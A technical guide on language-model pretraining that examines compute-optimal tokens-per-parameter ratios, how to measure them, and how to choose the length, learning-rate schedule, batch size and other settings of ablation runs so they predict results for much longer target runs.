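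According to its documentation, nanochat's default ratio of 10.5 tokens per parameter counts the main weight matrices and the output layer but not the embeddings. The documentation's example is a 20-layer model with 323 million parameters, of which 288 million are counted. Counting all of them would lower the ratio to 9.3, further from Chinchilla's, so the counting method can't explain why nanochat's ratio is half as large. The documentation gives two other reasons, which contradict each other, that smaller models benefit from more data per parameter and that they need less. Nanochat also differs from the 2022 setup in its optimizer and architecture, and nobody has yet separated these effects in the way Porian and colleagues did for the 2020 study.

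Higher-quality data may also lower the ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that better data favours larger models and fewer tokens. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because its rows differ in much more than data quality.

The table has no row for mixture-of-experts models. Developers publish the ratios they chose for training these models, which may not be the best for their compute. Liu and Gore expect such models to follow the same exponents with different coefficients, which would give them a different best ratio. Until someone measures that ratio, a team working on these models has little reason to assume twenty tokens per parameter, whether it counts total or active parameters.

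### Does the best ratio fall as compute grows?

The theory behind the fixed exponents predicts the same best ratio at every compute budget, because it gives model size and amount of text equal exponents. Liu and Gore argue that loss falls with the cube root of training time because of the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. They also argue that the losses from limited width and limited depth are inversely proportional to width and depth, respectively. The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 times the depth times the square of the width. In the best-shaped model, width and depth grow in proportion, so each grows with the cube root of N. The loss from limited size therefore falls as 1/N^(1/3), and the loss from a limited amount of text, D, falls as 1/D^(1/3).

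Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a falling ratio in the same Farseer runs. These researchers, who work at Meta, noticed that the 2022 formula makes its largest errors on very unbalanced runs, with far too little or far too much text for the model's size. The formula adds the two sources of loss together, so extra text is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. They added an exponent k to remove that restriction:

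L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

If k is 1, this is the 2022 formula. If k is below 1, each additional parameter helps more when there is more text. The fit on Farseer gave k = 0.41, and the average error on held-out runs within the measured range fell from 0.77% to 0.41%.

The new exponent, k, affects how the best ratio changes with compute only by changing the fitted values of α and β. For a fixed budget, the model size that minimises the expression in brackets also minimises the loss, so the rule for the best split keeps its form. Whether the ratio rises or falls still depends on which of α and β is larger. With k added, their fitted values on Farseer became 0.32 and 0.39, so the best ratio falls by about 22% for each tenfold increase in compute.

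Videau and colleagues also checked the trend without any scaling formula. They fitted smooth surfaces to the measured losses by two methods and looked for the points where 1% more parameters and 1% more text reduce the loss equally. In both cases, the ratio falls by nearly 30% for each tenfold increase in compute.

Liu and Gore get a constant ratio because they fix the exponents, so their estimate of 21 is not evidence against a falling ratio. They also fitted the Farseer runs with free exponents and got 0.30 ± 0.01 for size and 0.349 ± 0.009 for text, which they call broadly consistent with one third. But under the rule for the best split, these values make the ratio fall by about 16% per tenfold increase in compute. They had also removed the 80 runs with the highest losses as undertrained, and the additive formula fits unbalanced runs worst. A falling ratio is therefore the better-supported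 reading for Farseer.

Whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute probably depends on the training setup. Videau and colleagues repeated the fit on their own 134 runs, with a different mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and found that α was the larger exponent. The best ratio rose by about 18% for each tenfold increase in compute. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and architecture, and add that the way the learning rate and batch size are set can also shift it.

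The two analyses of Farseer also disagree about the size of the ratio, more at small budgets than at large ones. Videau and colleagues extrapolate a ratio of 20 to 40 tokens per parameter at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, close to the constant 21. Their trends give between 50 and 140 at 4×10²¹ FLOP, the top of the range used for fitting. The ordinary additive formula with free exponents gives about 380 at 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

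Such large differences are possible because the loss curve is so flat near its minimum. At a loss of 2.5, an average error of 0.41% is about 0.01 nats, which is enough to hide a fourfold difference in the ratio.

### Measuring the ratio in a new setup

A team whose data, architecture or optimizer is unusual can measure its own ratio with a moderate amount of compute. The example sweep in the nanochat documentation trains models of seven depths at each of four budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 28 runs together take about 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP, as much as training one 1-billion-parameter model at 1x.

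The team should first decide which parameters to count. The count should include every matrix the model multiplies by when it processes a token, including the output layer. Embeddings can be included or left out, since looking up a token's vector takes almost no arithmetic, but the choice has to be the same for every model and reported with the result. A ratio of 10.5 calculated without embeddings isn't directly comparable to one that counts them. For very small models or long contexts, calculating the compute layer by layer is safer than relying on 6ND.

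The budgets should cover at least a factor of ten, and the largest should be near the compute of the planned ablation runs, so that the team doesn't have to extrapolate a trend whose direction is uncertain. Porian and colleagues used twelve budgets, each double the last. A wider range is worth the extra compute only if the team also wants to predict the best ratio for a much larger model.

At each budget the team trains about seven sizes, each roughly 1.4 times as large as the one before. Each step halves the ratio of tokens to parameters, so seven sizes cover a 64-fold range. Porian and colleagues kept to ratios between 1 and 100. The lowest loss should come near the middle of the range. If it comes at either end, the team needs more sizes on that side. The models should also stay similar in shape. Porian and colleagues always kept the width between 32 and 64 times the number of layers.

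Tuning takes the most work, but skipping it can change the ratio a study finds, as it did in 2020. Porian and colleagues tried many learning rates and batch sizes on models of 5 million to 108 million parameters, fitted a trend to the best settings, and checked it on a model of 220 million parameters before using it for larger ones. This search used about as much compute as one of their scaling experiments. They saved much of that compute elsewhere by keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up, because a single run of each model size then gives a loss for every compute budget. With a decaying learning rate, each budget needs its own run. They had tuned for runs of twenty tokens per parameter, which could have biased the answer towards twenty, but a further analysis showed no significant effect.

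*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) finds the batch size with fewer runs. It splits the text term of the loss formula into one term for the number of tokens per batch and another for the number of updates, so that runs with a poor batch size also help fit the formula. Testing two batch sizes for each combination of model size and amount of text gave nearly the same rule as a full search, with 28% of the runs. The formula is less reliable for dividing compute between parameters and text, because on one of the two datasets the fit put the unavoidable part of the loss at about zero, which can't be right for natural language.

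Researchers should measure the loss on text that the models didn't train on, and the choice of text matters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares training datasets by training 53 models on each, at budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 6×10²¹ FLOP. It measures the loss on the text of benchmark questions, because training text that is easy to predict gives a low training loss whatever its quality. A team that cares about such benchmarks can use the loss on the same kind of text to find its best ratio.

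The last step is to find the lowest point of each isoFLOP curve and draw a line through these points. Porian and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by many times adding random noise to the measured losses, about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and finding the minimum again. It also helps to repeat the fit without the smallest budget, where poor tuning distorts the results most. If the team also fits a loss formula, it should start the search from many points, check that it has converged, and keep all the decimals of the exponents.

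For planning ablations, an answer within a factor of two is usually good enough, since an error of that size hardly raises the loss.

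## Choosing how long to train an ablation model

An ablation run has to show which option will do better in a different and usually much longer run, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't settle how long the ablation should be. It is easier to choose the target run first, then the total compute for all the variants, then the size of the test model, and the ratio last. Once the team knows its compute per run, choosing the model's size also sets the ratio, because a smaller model leaves more tokens for each parameter.

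### The target run

Most current models were trained on far more than twenty tokens per parameter. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked the published figures for 257 base models, which have finished their main training but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The table gives their medians. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token.

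| Type of model | Median tokens per parameter | Multiple of Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, below 1 billion parameters | 6,800 | 340x |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 52x |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 | 10x |
| Mixture-of-experts, active parameters only | 1,640 | 82x |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters falls as models get larger, partly because text is limited. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would need 104 trillion tokens to reach the median ratio of the next smaller size group, nearly three times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Some recent models are also well below the median for their type. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion active parameters out of 688 billion, trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens before its final stages, or about 250 tokens per active parameter. Its developers worked to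 a fixed compute budget and used fewer tokens than for the previous version.

Developers go past the 2022 ratio mainly because of what a model costs to use. Nikhil Sardana and colleagues, in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add up the compute for training and use. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and later processes T tokens for its users needs

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

FLOP in total. The developer chooses a loss and looks for the N and D that reach it at the lowest total.

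In their example of a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of inference, the 2022 formula gives about 1.7 trillion training tokens. Training takes 3.0×10²³ FLOP and inference takes another 6.0×10²³. A 13.6-billion-parameter model needs 4.8 trillion training tokens and 3.9×10²³ FLOP to reach the same loss, but only 2.7×10²³ FLOP for inference, so the total falls from 9.0×10²³ to 6.6×10²³. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the best model is even smaller, with about 11.5 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion training tokens (220 per parameter), and would save about 43% of the total.

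The saving in money can be much larger than the saving in compute, because chips are inefficient when a model generates text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assume that training uses 50% of a chip's capacity and that generating text uses 1%. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters needs only 1.3% more compute than the model of the same quality that needs the least, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

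None of this applies to the ablation model, which processes little text after training apart from benchmark questions and isn't served to users. T is close to zero, so training on about twenty tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least compute. The difficulty is that the training lengths of the ablation model and the target are now chosen for different reasons.

### Compute for all the runs

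Suppose a team plans to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or 1,000 tokens per parameter, which is close to the median for its size. The target run takes 5.4×10²² FLOP, and the team allows a tenth of that for ablations. This is a modest share, since Hugging Face used more than half as much compute on ablations and debugging for SmolLM3 as on the main run. The team keeps a third of the ablation budget for longer runs to confirm the most important results, which leaves 3.6×10²¹ FLOP for the first round.

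The team wants to test fourteen changes against a baseline and to train each version twice, to see how much results vary by chance. The first round therefore has thirty runs of 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP each. At 1x, each run would train 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens.

At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train. If the team tested the full 3-billion-parameter model at 1x, it could do only three runs in the first round instead of thirty. Training longer at the same size adds less compute, because going from 1x to 5x multiplies it by only five.

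Li and colleagues' *DataComp-LM* gives training times for five scales, three at 1x, one at 2x and one at 5x. One run with 6.9 billion parameters at 1x takes 3,700 H100 hours, which is enough for three runs with 1.4 billion parameters at 5x, fifteen with 1.4 billion at 1x, or 142 with 412 million at 1x. The 6.9-billion model needs about 285 times as many FLOP as the 412-million one but only about 142 times as many hours, probably because large models use the chips more fully.

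### The case for 1x

Shorter runs let a team test more changes, which is probably the main practical reason for stopping at 1x. But this reason only applies if the model size is fixed. The team above could move to 5x and keep all thirty runs by shrinking the model from 1 billion to 450 million parameters and training it on 45 billion tokens. There are limits to how small the model can be, though. Very small models score at chance on many benchmarks, and embeddings take up much of their parameter count. In the smallest model that Huang and colleagues trained, embeddings make up 55% of the 60 million parameters.

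A fixed ratio of tokens to parameters also keeps models of different sizes comparable. When every size gets the same number of tokens, as in the GPT-3 series, a change in the result could come from either size or training length relative to size. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing training text at 1x. Scores with 412 million parameters correlated at 0.885 with scores at 6.9 billion, which is a good result for runs that use less than 1% of the compute. With 1.4 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.919.

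However, any fixed ratio makes sizes comparable in this way. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. When they plotted loss against compute separately for each ratio up to 500, the lines for ratios of 20 and above were nearly parallel. Loss therefore falls with compute about as regularly at 100 or 500 tokens per parameter as at 20. DataDecide, a later suite of models for comparing datasets, uses 5x, or 100 tokens per parameter, at every size.

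Teams may also choose 1x so that they can compare their results with published ones. This is a weaker reason than it seems, because two runs of the same length can differ in many other ways. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025), a set of public baseline models, provides a check on this by comparing its own models with two from Hugging Face. Hugging Face trained one on C4, a dataset of web text, and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages. All the models compared have 1.7 billion parameters, but Hugging Face trained its models on 350 billion tokens, while the *open-sci-ref* models were trained on 300 billion tokens of the same two datasets.

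The Hugging Face models averaged 50.6% across the benchmarks with C4 and 54.1% with FineWeb-Edu, while the open-sci-ref models averaged 54.8% and 54.9%. FineWeb-Edu's advantage was 3.5 points with one training procedure and 0.1 with the other. These are single runs, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a team clearly needs its own baseline whatever ratio it chooses. Public baselines are also no longer limited to 1x. The open-sci-ref models have up to 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion tokens, with checkpoints saved along the way.

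The remaining reason to train at 1x is the one behind the rule itself, that 1x gives the lowest loss for the compute. The next table shows how large this advantage is for a run of 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP, using the corrected constants. "Compute lost" is the share of its compute that a 1x run could save and still match the loss in that row. The last column gives the share of the loss above the unavoidable minimum that comes from limited model size rather than limited text.

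| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Extra loss compared with 1x | Compute lost | Share of loss from limited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 80 billion | 320 | 0.080 | 45% | 73% |
| 500 million | 40 billion | 80 | 0.018 | 13% | 62% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 billion | 10 billion | 5 | 0.026 | 18% | 38% |
| 3 billion | 6.7 billion | 2.2 | 0.063 | 38% | 31% |
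| Target: 3 billion | 3 trillion | 1,000 | – | – | 81% |

Moving from 20 tokens per parameter to 5 or 80 raises the loss by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats. The team can therefore choose any ratio from 5 to 80 for other reasons and lose less than a fifth of its compute.

### What a run at 1x can miss

The team wants a run that separates two variants clearly and ranks them as the target run would. A run at 1x minimises the loss, but the 2022 study gives no evidence that the same ratio also meets these two goals.

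As the last column of the table shows, limited size and limited text contribute about equally to the loss at 1x, but in the target run 81% comes from limited size, because the model has already trained on so much text. By the corrected formula, 1% more parameters would reduce the target run's loss about four times as much as 1% more text, whereas at 1x the two would help about equally. A change that works like extra parameters should therefore help more as training gets longer, and one that works like extra text should help less. The formula is least certain at such high ratios of tokens to parameters. But Sardana and colleagues found that fits to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimate the value of further text, so the true imbalance may be larger.

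Huang and colleagues tested latent feedback, which passes the model's final internal state for each token into its input for the next one. This makes the model behave as if it had more parameters, but training needs extra passes over the text and uses about 1.25 times as much compute per token. At equal compute, the model with feedback therefore trains on about 20% fewer tokens.

For models with 271 million parameters, embeddings included, this was the outcome at equal compute:

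| Tokens per parameter for the standard model | Loss, standard model | Loss, latent feedback | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.469 | 2.491 | Standard |
| 19 | 2.389 | 2.399 | Standard |
| 38 | 2.328 | 2.332 | Standard |
| 76 | 2.277 | 2.274 | Latent feedback |
| 152 | 2.237 | 2.229 | Latent feedback |
| 265 | 2.211 | 2.199 | Latent feedback |

Huang and colleagues exclude embeddings from their parameter counts, so their ratios are about a third higher than these. With an ablation at 1x, the team would have rejected latent feedback by 0.010 nats. That gap is well outside the variation between repeated runs, since its standard deviation was less than 0.002 in Huang and colleagues' tests on a smaller model. Repeating the 1x run would only have made the team more confident in the wrong answer for a long target run. Testing a larger model at 1x wouldn't have helped either, because the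 ranking also changed between 12.5 and 100 tokens per non-embedding parameter at all three other model sizes.

Latent feedback has this advantage only if the size of the model is fixed. Huang and colleagues estimate that a standard model enlarged to use the same compute would have a lower loss than latent feedback in every case they fitted. But developers of small models often fix the size in advance because of memory or the cost of running the model.

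Datasets can also look better at 1x than they will in the target run. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) mixed benchmark questions into training text. At 1x, a model with 774 million parameters correctly answered about 65% of the questions it had seen four times, compared with 49% of similar questions it had never seen. For a model with 124 million parameters that had seen each question twelve times, the gap was 18 percentage points at 2x but no longer detectable at 15x, because later training on other text had made the model forget the questions.

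In an ablation at 1x, a dataset could therefore beat another only because it contains more benchmark questions, and this advantage could disappear by the end of a long target run. The team should remove such questions from both datasets in any case, but training the ablation models longer gives some protection against any the team misses.

Sometimes the number of tokens matters more than the ratio. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's web article about its dataset of the same name, explains why the team couldn't judge the removal of duplicate pages from samples of 28 billion tokens. In its example, every page occurs 100 times in a collection of 20 trillion tokens. A page in a random sample of 28 billion tokens then has only about a 13% chance of occurring there again, compared with about 83% in a sample of 350 billion. Taking the smaller sample already removes most of the duplicates, so removing the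 rest can't make much difference. A smaller model wouldn't solve this at 1x, because it would train on even less text. The team tested duplicate removal with 350 billion tokens.

Some comparisons are less sensitive to length. In the open-sci-ref runs, the eight datasets ranked in largely the same order throughout training and across model sizes, although the gaps were wider for larger models. Wang and colleagues used a small model to rank fourteen versions of the training data for a tuned model with 410 million parameters, and they also varied the small model's ratio. They concluded that its learning rate affected the ranking more than its ratio, batch size or weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small). So 1x is often good enough for choosing between filters of similar strictness, but it is riskier for changes that alter the number of parameters, the compute per token or the amount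 of repeated text.

No single ratio separates every pair of variants best. In the table for latent feedback, the difference shrinks to zero as training gets longer, then grows in the other direction. A small difference at one length may therefore mean that the two variants are equivalent, or that the run ended near the point where their ranking reverses. Training at two lengths is usually enough to tell which.

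### A smaller model or an early stop

A team can reduce the compute an ablation needs by shrinking the model or by training the full-size model on much less text. Hugging Face used both methods for SmolLM3. A run of its usual test model, with about 1 billion parameters, took about a day and a half on eight H100 chips. A run of the full 3-billion-parameter model, stopped after less than 1% of the tokens in its final training run, took nearly seven times as much compute.

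Testing the full-size model means the team doesn't have to assume that a result carries over from one size to another. It also shows the real memory use and speed, and any instability that appears early. But it doesn't bring the ratio of tokens to parameters closer to that of the final run. The full-size SmolLM3 test had 33 tokens per parameter and the small one 45, compared with 3,700 in the final run. By the corrected formula, limited model size accounts for about 55% of the loss above the minimum in both tests.

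With less compute, stopping a full-size model early makes the test less like the target run. If the team in the worked example trained its full 3 billion parameters with 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP, it would get only 2.2 tokens per parameter. Limited size would then account for 31% of the loss, compared with 50% for a smaller model at 1x and 81% in the target run. A smaller model is the better choice unless the question is about size, speed or stability, or the team has enough compute for at least about twenty tokens per parameter at full size.

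Ablations for the largest models have to be run on smaller proxies in practice. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, while its proxy had 3 billion parameters in total, 0.5 billion of them active. Training Kimi K2 on only twenty tokens per active parameter would take 1.2×10²³ FLOP, over 4,000 times as much as training the proxy at the same ratio. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but the proxy used a sixth of its parameters on each token, compared with about 3% in Kimi K2. That difference alone could change the result of a test of how many experts to use.

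Ablation runs from 2026 vary widely in length. Clara Meister's *Tokenizer ablations* is a collection of 220 models for comparing tokenizers. The largest group is 97 models with 1.27 billion parameters, each trained on 9.2 billion tokens, or about 0.4x the compute-optimal length. Training them at 1x would have taken nearly three times the compute. Models in the three smaller sizes were each trained on 3.5 billion tokens, so tokens per parameter rise from 6 to 16 as the models get smaller. If two tokenizers swap ranks between these sizes, the cause could be either model size or training length.

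*Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) compares ordinary language models with looped ones, which save parameters by running the same layers several times. Most runs used 50 tokens per parameter, but the researchers repeated the comparison for the smallest models at about 400. A simple looped model with 136 million parameters had a loss 0.014 nats higher than an ordinary model with 238 million at the shorter length, and 0.033 nats higher at the longer one. The short runs therefore showed less than half the loss gap of the long runs. The study also tested a design called mHC, which changes how layers pass information to each other. Its loss was 0.007 nats lower than the ordinary model's in the short runs, but no lower in the long ones.

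This check took little compute because the models were small. Each long run used about 1.4×10²⁰ FLOP, half as much as one of FineWeb's short filter tests.

At least one large developer now uses longer runs for most of its tests. To develop its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) trained a series of model sizes at a fixed number of tokens per active parameter and compared the resulting curves, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of reading notes on the company's technical report. Most tests of architecture used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which the notes describe as close to compute-optimal, while the main run used 500 to 1,000. The tests were therefore shorter than the main run by a factor of 2.5 to 10, compared with about 80 to 110 for SmolLM3.

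The table compares the designs by ratio. All parameter counts include embeddings where the developers counted them.

| Design | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer comparison, largest group | 1.27 billion | 9.2 billion | 7 | 7×10¹⁹ |
| FineWeb filter test | 1.71 billion | 28 billion | 16 | 2.9×10²⁰ |
| *DataComp-LM*, 1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 21 | 2.4×10²⁰ |
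| SmolLM3, full size | 3 billion | 100 billion | 33 | 1.8×10²¹ |
| SmolLM3, small model | 1 billion | 45 billion | 45 | 2.7×10²⁰ |
| Looped models, smallest size | 238 million | 12.5 billion | 53 | 1.8×10¹⁹ |
| *DataComp-LM*, 5x | 1.4 billion | 144 billion | 103 | 1.2×10²¹ |
| FineWeb confirmation run | 1.71 billion | 350 billion | 205 | 3.6×10²¹ |
| Looped models, long check | 238 million | 100 billion | 420 | 1.4×10²⁰ |

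FineWeb's approach of running many short tests and a few long ones suits most teams. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models in about 80,000 H100 hours, an average of about 1,100 hours each. At the speeds in *DataComp-LM*, a short filter test would take about 290 hours, so the long runs probably used most of the time. A team that budgets only for short runs will have no compute left to confirm their results with longer ones.

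In the worked example, the first round could use 500 million parameters and 40 billion tokens instead of 1 billion and 20 billion. Each run would use the same compute, but the ratio would rise from 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, which is closer to the target's. The larger model is preferable if the smaller one can't score above chance on the benchmarks. If the smaller one is good enough, the team can use the 1.8×10²¹ FLOP it kept back to train the baseline and the most important change again on 300 billion tokens each, or 600 tokens per parameter. Only the training length differs between the two rounds, so if the baseline and the change switch order, model size can't be the cause.

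## Schedule, tuning and noise in a short run

A test run of a sensible length can still rank two options in the wrong order. The team may read the loss before the learning rate has come down, keep settings that suit a much longer run, or mistake a chance difference for a real one. These mistakes can happen at any ratio of tokens to parameters, and preventing most of them takes less compute than a longer run.

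### Comparing finished runs

Under a cosine schedule, for years the usual choice for language models, the learning rate rises during warm-up and then falls along half a cosine wave, typically to 10% of its peak. The team has to fix the length of that fall in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues tried schedules that were up to five times as long as the run itself, and the final loss became clearly worse once the schedule overshot the run by more than 25%. The cosine formula gives the learning rate left at the end of each of their runs, ignoring warm-up:

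| Schedule length divided by run length | Share of the schedule completed | Learning rate at the end, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 12% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 20% | 91% |

While the learning rate is high, each batch moves the parameters a long way, and the differences between batches keep the loss up. Lowering the rate lets the parameters settle. In the worked example, a 500-million-parameter model on a cosine schedule of 300 billion tokens is still at 96% of its peak rate after 40 billion, so its checkpoint at that point is a poor substitute for a finished run of 40 billion tokens.

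This distorts comparisons because the missing decay raises the loss of some options more than others. If the schedule is 25% longer than the run, the run ends 80% of the way through it. AdamW overtakes Adam at about that point in the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which plotted the crossover for models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so a test of those two optimizers would show a tie.

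Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal between learning rates in *ArchSpace*, which describes a public platform for recording and checking tests of new model architectures. As a baseline, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on about 150 billion tokens, using eleven combinations of peak learning rate and batch size. The rate stayed constant until the last 20% of the updates and then fell to a tenth of its peak. Before the decay, lower rates gave lower losses at every batch size. With batches of 4 million tokens, a peak rate of 0.003 ranked eighth of the eleven combinations before the decay but first at the end of training, while 0.0008 fell from first to last.

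The decay lowered the losses by 0.09 to 0.18 nats, generally more at higher peak learning rates, and the final losses of all eleven runs were within 0.024 nats of each other. Differences between the runs before the decay therefore mainly reflected how much further each run's loss would fall. For this reason, Wang, Zhu and colleagues compare runs only after the schedule is complete. The final learning rate also matters. In the 2022 study, a tenfold decay and a decay to zero gave nearly the same loss, but a fivefold decay was clearly worse.

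### One run, several finished lengths

If the learning rate stays constant until a short final decay, or cooldown, the team doesn't need a separate full run for each training length. The team saves checkpoints during the constant phase and starts a cooldown from any checkpoint it needs. Each cooldown produces a finished model, and the original run can continue at the high learning rate.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs on a 210-million-parameter model. With a linear cooldown over the last 20% of the updates, the new schedule matched the best cosine runs at several lengths. Its best peak learning rate was about half that of cosine, so a rate tuned for cosine is too high for the new schedule. The cooldown worked slightly better when the rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly,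 following 1 − √x, where x is the share of the cooldown completed. Extending the cooldown beyond about 20% helped little, and 5% was nearly enough in a run of 200,000 updates. On benchmarks, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.3% with cosine and 46.2% with the cooldown.

The saving depends on how many lengths the team wants. Suppose it wants finished models at 40, 80, 160 and 300 billion tokens. Separate runs take 580 billion tokens in total, while one constant phase of 240 billion plus cooldowns of 8, 16, 32 and 60 billion takes 356 billion, or 39% less. If the team wants only the shortest and longest, the saving falls to 9%. Hägele and colleagues estimate that this method would have reduced the compute for the 2022 study's runs, which used four lengths for each model size, from 5.6×10²³ to 2.4×10²³ FLOP.

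This design needs a stored checkpoint and a separate cooldown for every training length, so *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) doesn't count it as a schedule that allows a team to stop at any time. The finished models share their early training, so they aren't independent repeats of the experiment. They also share one warm-up, one peak learning rate and usually one batch size, although the best values of all three can change with length.

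Two methods do without the cooldown. Averaging the parameters from recent updates improves a model taken from the constant phase, but in tests by Hägele and colleagues it didn't reach as low a loss as a cooldown. Schedule-free optimizers build a running average into training. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) explains that the averaged parameters then move as if the learning rate were falling in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The version that Hägele and colleagues tried was sensitive to its momentum settings, and with one common choice the loss rose towards the end of training. Both methods are useful for monitoring a run, but a cooldown is safer for deciding between two close options.

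### Settings that change with training length

Teams often take the settings for a test run from an earlier large run because it was carefully tuned, but several of those settings suit only a run of that length.

Batch size is the clearest example of a setting whose best value depends on the length of the run. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at the chip maker Cerebras, using 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter for most comparisons. They found that the best batch size grows roughly as D^0.4, where D is the number of training tokens, and doesn't depend on model size. Schaipp compares published exponents, which range from 0.38 to 0.69. Across that range, going from 40 billion to 300 billion tokens multiplies the best batch size by 2.2 to 4.

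A batch size that suits a long run gives a short one too few updates. The fit by Bergsma and colleagues puts the best batch for 3 trillion tokens, the target in the worked example, at about 1,800 sequences (stretches of text that the model processes as one piece). When they trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12.2 billion tokens, or 1x, its loss rose from 2.563 with 252 sequences per batch to 2.592 with 1,008 and 2.637 with 2,016, even though they had retuned the weight decay each time. The total increase of 0.074 nats is seven times the gap by which latent feedback lost at 1x. An oversized batch would raise the loss of both options in an ablation, but probably not equally, because a change that speeds up learning per update looks better in a run with few updates than in one with many.

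Weight decay works together with the other settings. At each update, AdamW shrinks every parameter by a fraction η × λ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The influence of an old update therefore fades over about 1/(ηλ) updates. Bergsma and colleagues divide this by the total number of updates, which is D/B for a batch size B, and get

τ = B / (η × λ × D),

roughly the share of the run that the final parameters average over. The best τ falls approximately as one over the square root of the tokens-per-parameter ratio. From 80 to 600 tokens per parameter, it falls by a factor of 2.7. If the batch size and learning rate stay the same, λ has to fall by that factor as well. If the batch grows as D^0.4, λ falls by only about a fifth, because the larger batch makes up for most of the change. A λ copied from a long run with the same batch size is therefore too small for a short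 one. The penalty is usually modest. For a model of 111 million parameters at 200 tokens per parameter, tuning λ lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805. But many ablations are looking for a difference of about that size.

Warm-up is harder to set by rule. If a short run copies the number of warm-up updates from a longer one, warm-up takes up a larger share of the run, which was one of the faults in the 2020 scaling study. The usual remedy is to make warm-up a fixed share of the run, but Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found that this isn't right in general either. They trained models of 60 million to 350 million parameters for up to 128,000 updates. At low peak learning rates, little or no warm-up was best at every run length. At high rates, the best warm-up was longer for longer runs, and in the best runs it took up 23% to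 39% of updates.

Their explanation uses a simplified loss surface that curves by different amounts in different directions. In a direction with curvature h, one update multiplies the remaining loss by (1 − ηh)², where η is the learning rate. If ηh is 0.01, the multiplier is 0.98, and halving the learning rate only slows progress. If ηh is 1.99, the multiplier is also 0.98, because each update jumps across the valley and lands almost as far up the other side. In that case, halving the learning rate removes nearly all the remaining loss in that direction in one update. A long warm-up spends more time at low learning rates, so it reduces the loss in steep directions but slows progress in shallow ones. The slower progress shows up first. In one pair of runs, the one with the longer warm-up was still behind when both warm-ups had ended and moved ahead only later.

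These runs kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, though adding a decay largely preserved the ranking. The result matters for ablations because warm-up also changes which learning rate appears best. When Topollai and Choromanska limited warm-up to 1,000 updates, high learning rates that were competitive after a longer warm-up performed poorly or failed.

Researchers disagree on whether the best learning rate rises or falls as the number of training tokens, D, grows. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compare fits for a model of fixed size, with the batch size also at its best. In their own fits the rate falls slowly, as D^−0.15, while in two earlier studies it rises, as D^0.09 and D^0.31. The long runs by Wang, Zhu and colleagues contradicted their own rule. The rule was fitted to runs of about ten tokens per parameter at that model size and predicted a best rate of about 0.0008 for the 150-billion-token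 run, but 0.003 turned out best. The short runs had a different warm-up, which may explain part of the miss. A team can use such a rule to choose where to start searching, but it should select the rate from measured losses at the length it will use.

That search affects whether a comparison is fair, since a baseline has usually had more tuning than the change tested against it. *ArchSpace* lets contributors reuse the baseline's settings, search over model sizes with the baseline's learning rate and batch size, or also tune the learning rate and batch size, for example on a grid of four values each. The first option suits small changes that barely shift the best settings. A full search takes a lot of compute. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used about eleven times the compute of one complete run to tune their 1-billion-parameter baseline. A safeguard that takes less compute is to run both the baseline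 and the change at half and double the usual learning rate, then compare the best result of each.

### How small a difference the runs can show

A run's seed is the number that sets its random starting parameters and the order of the text, so chance differences arise between runs with different seeds. The team needs to know how much results vary between seeds before it can interpret a gap between two options.

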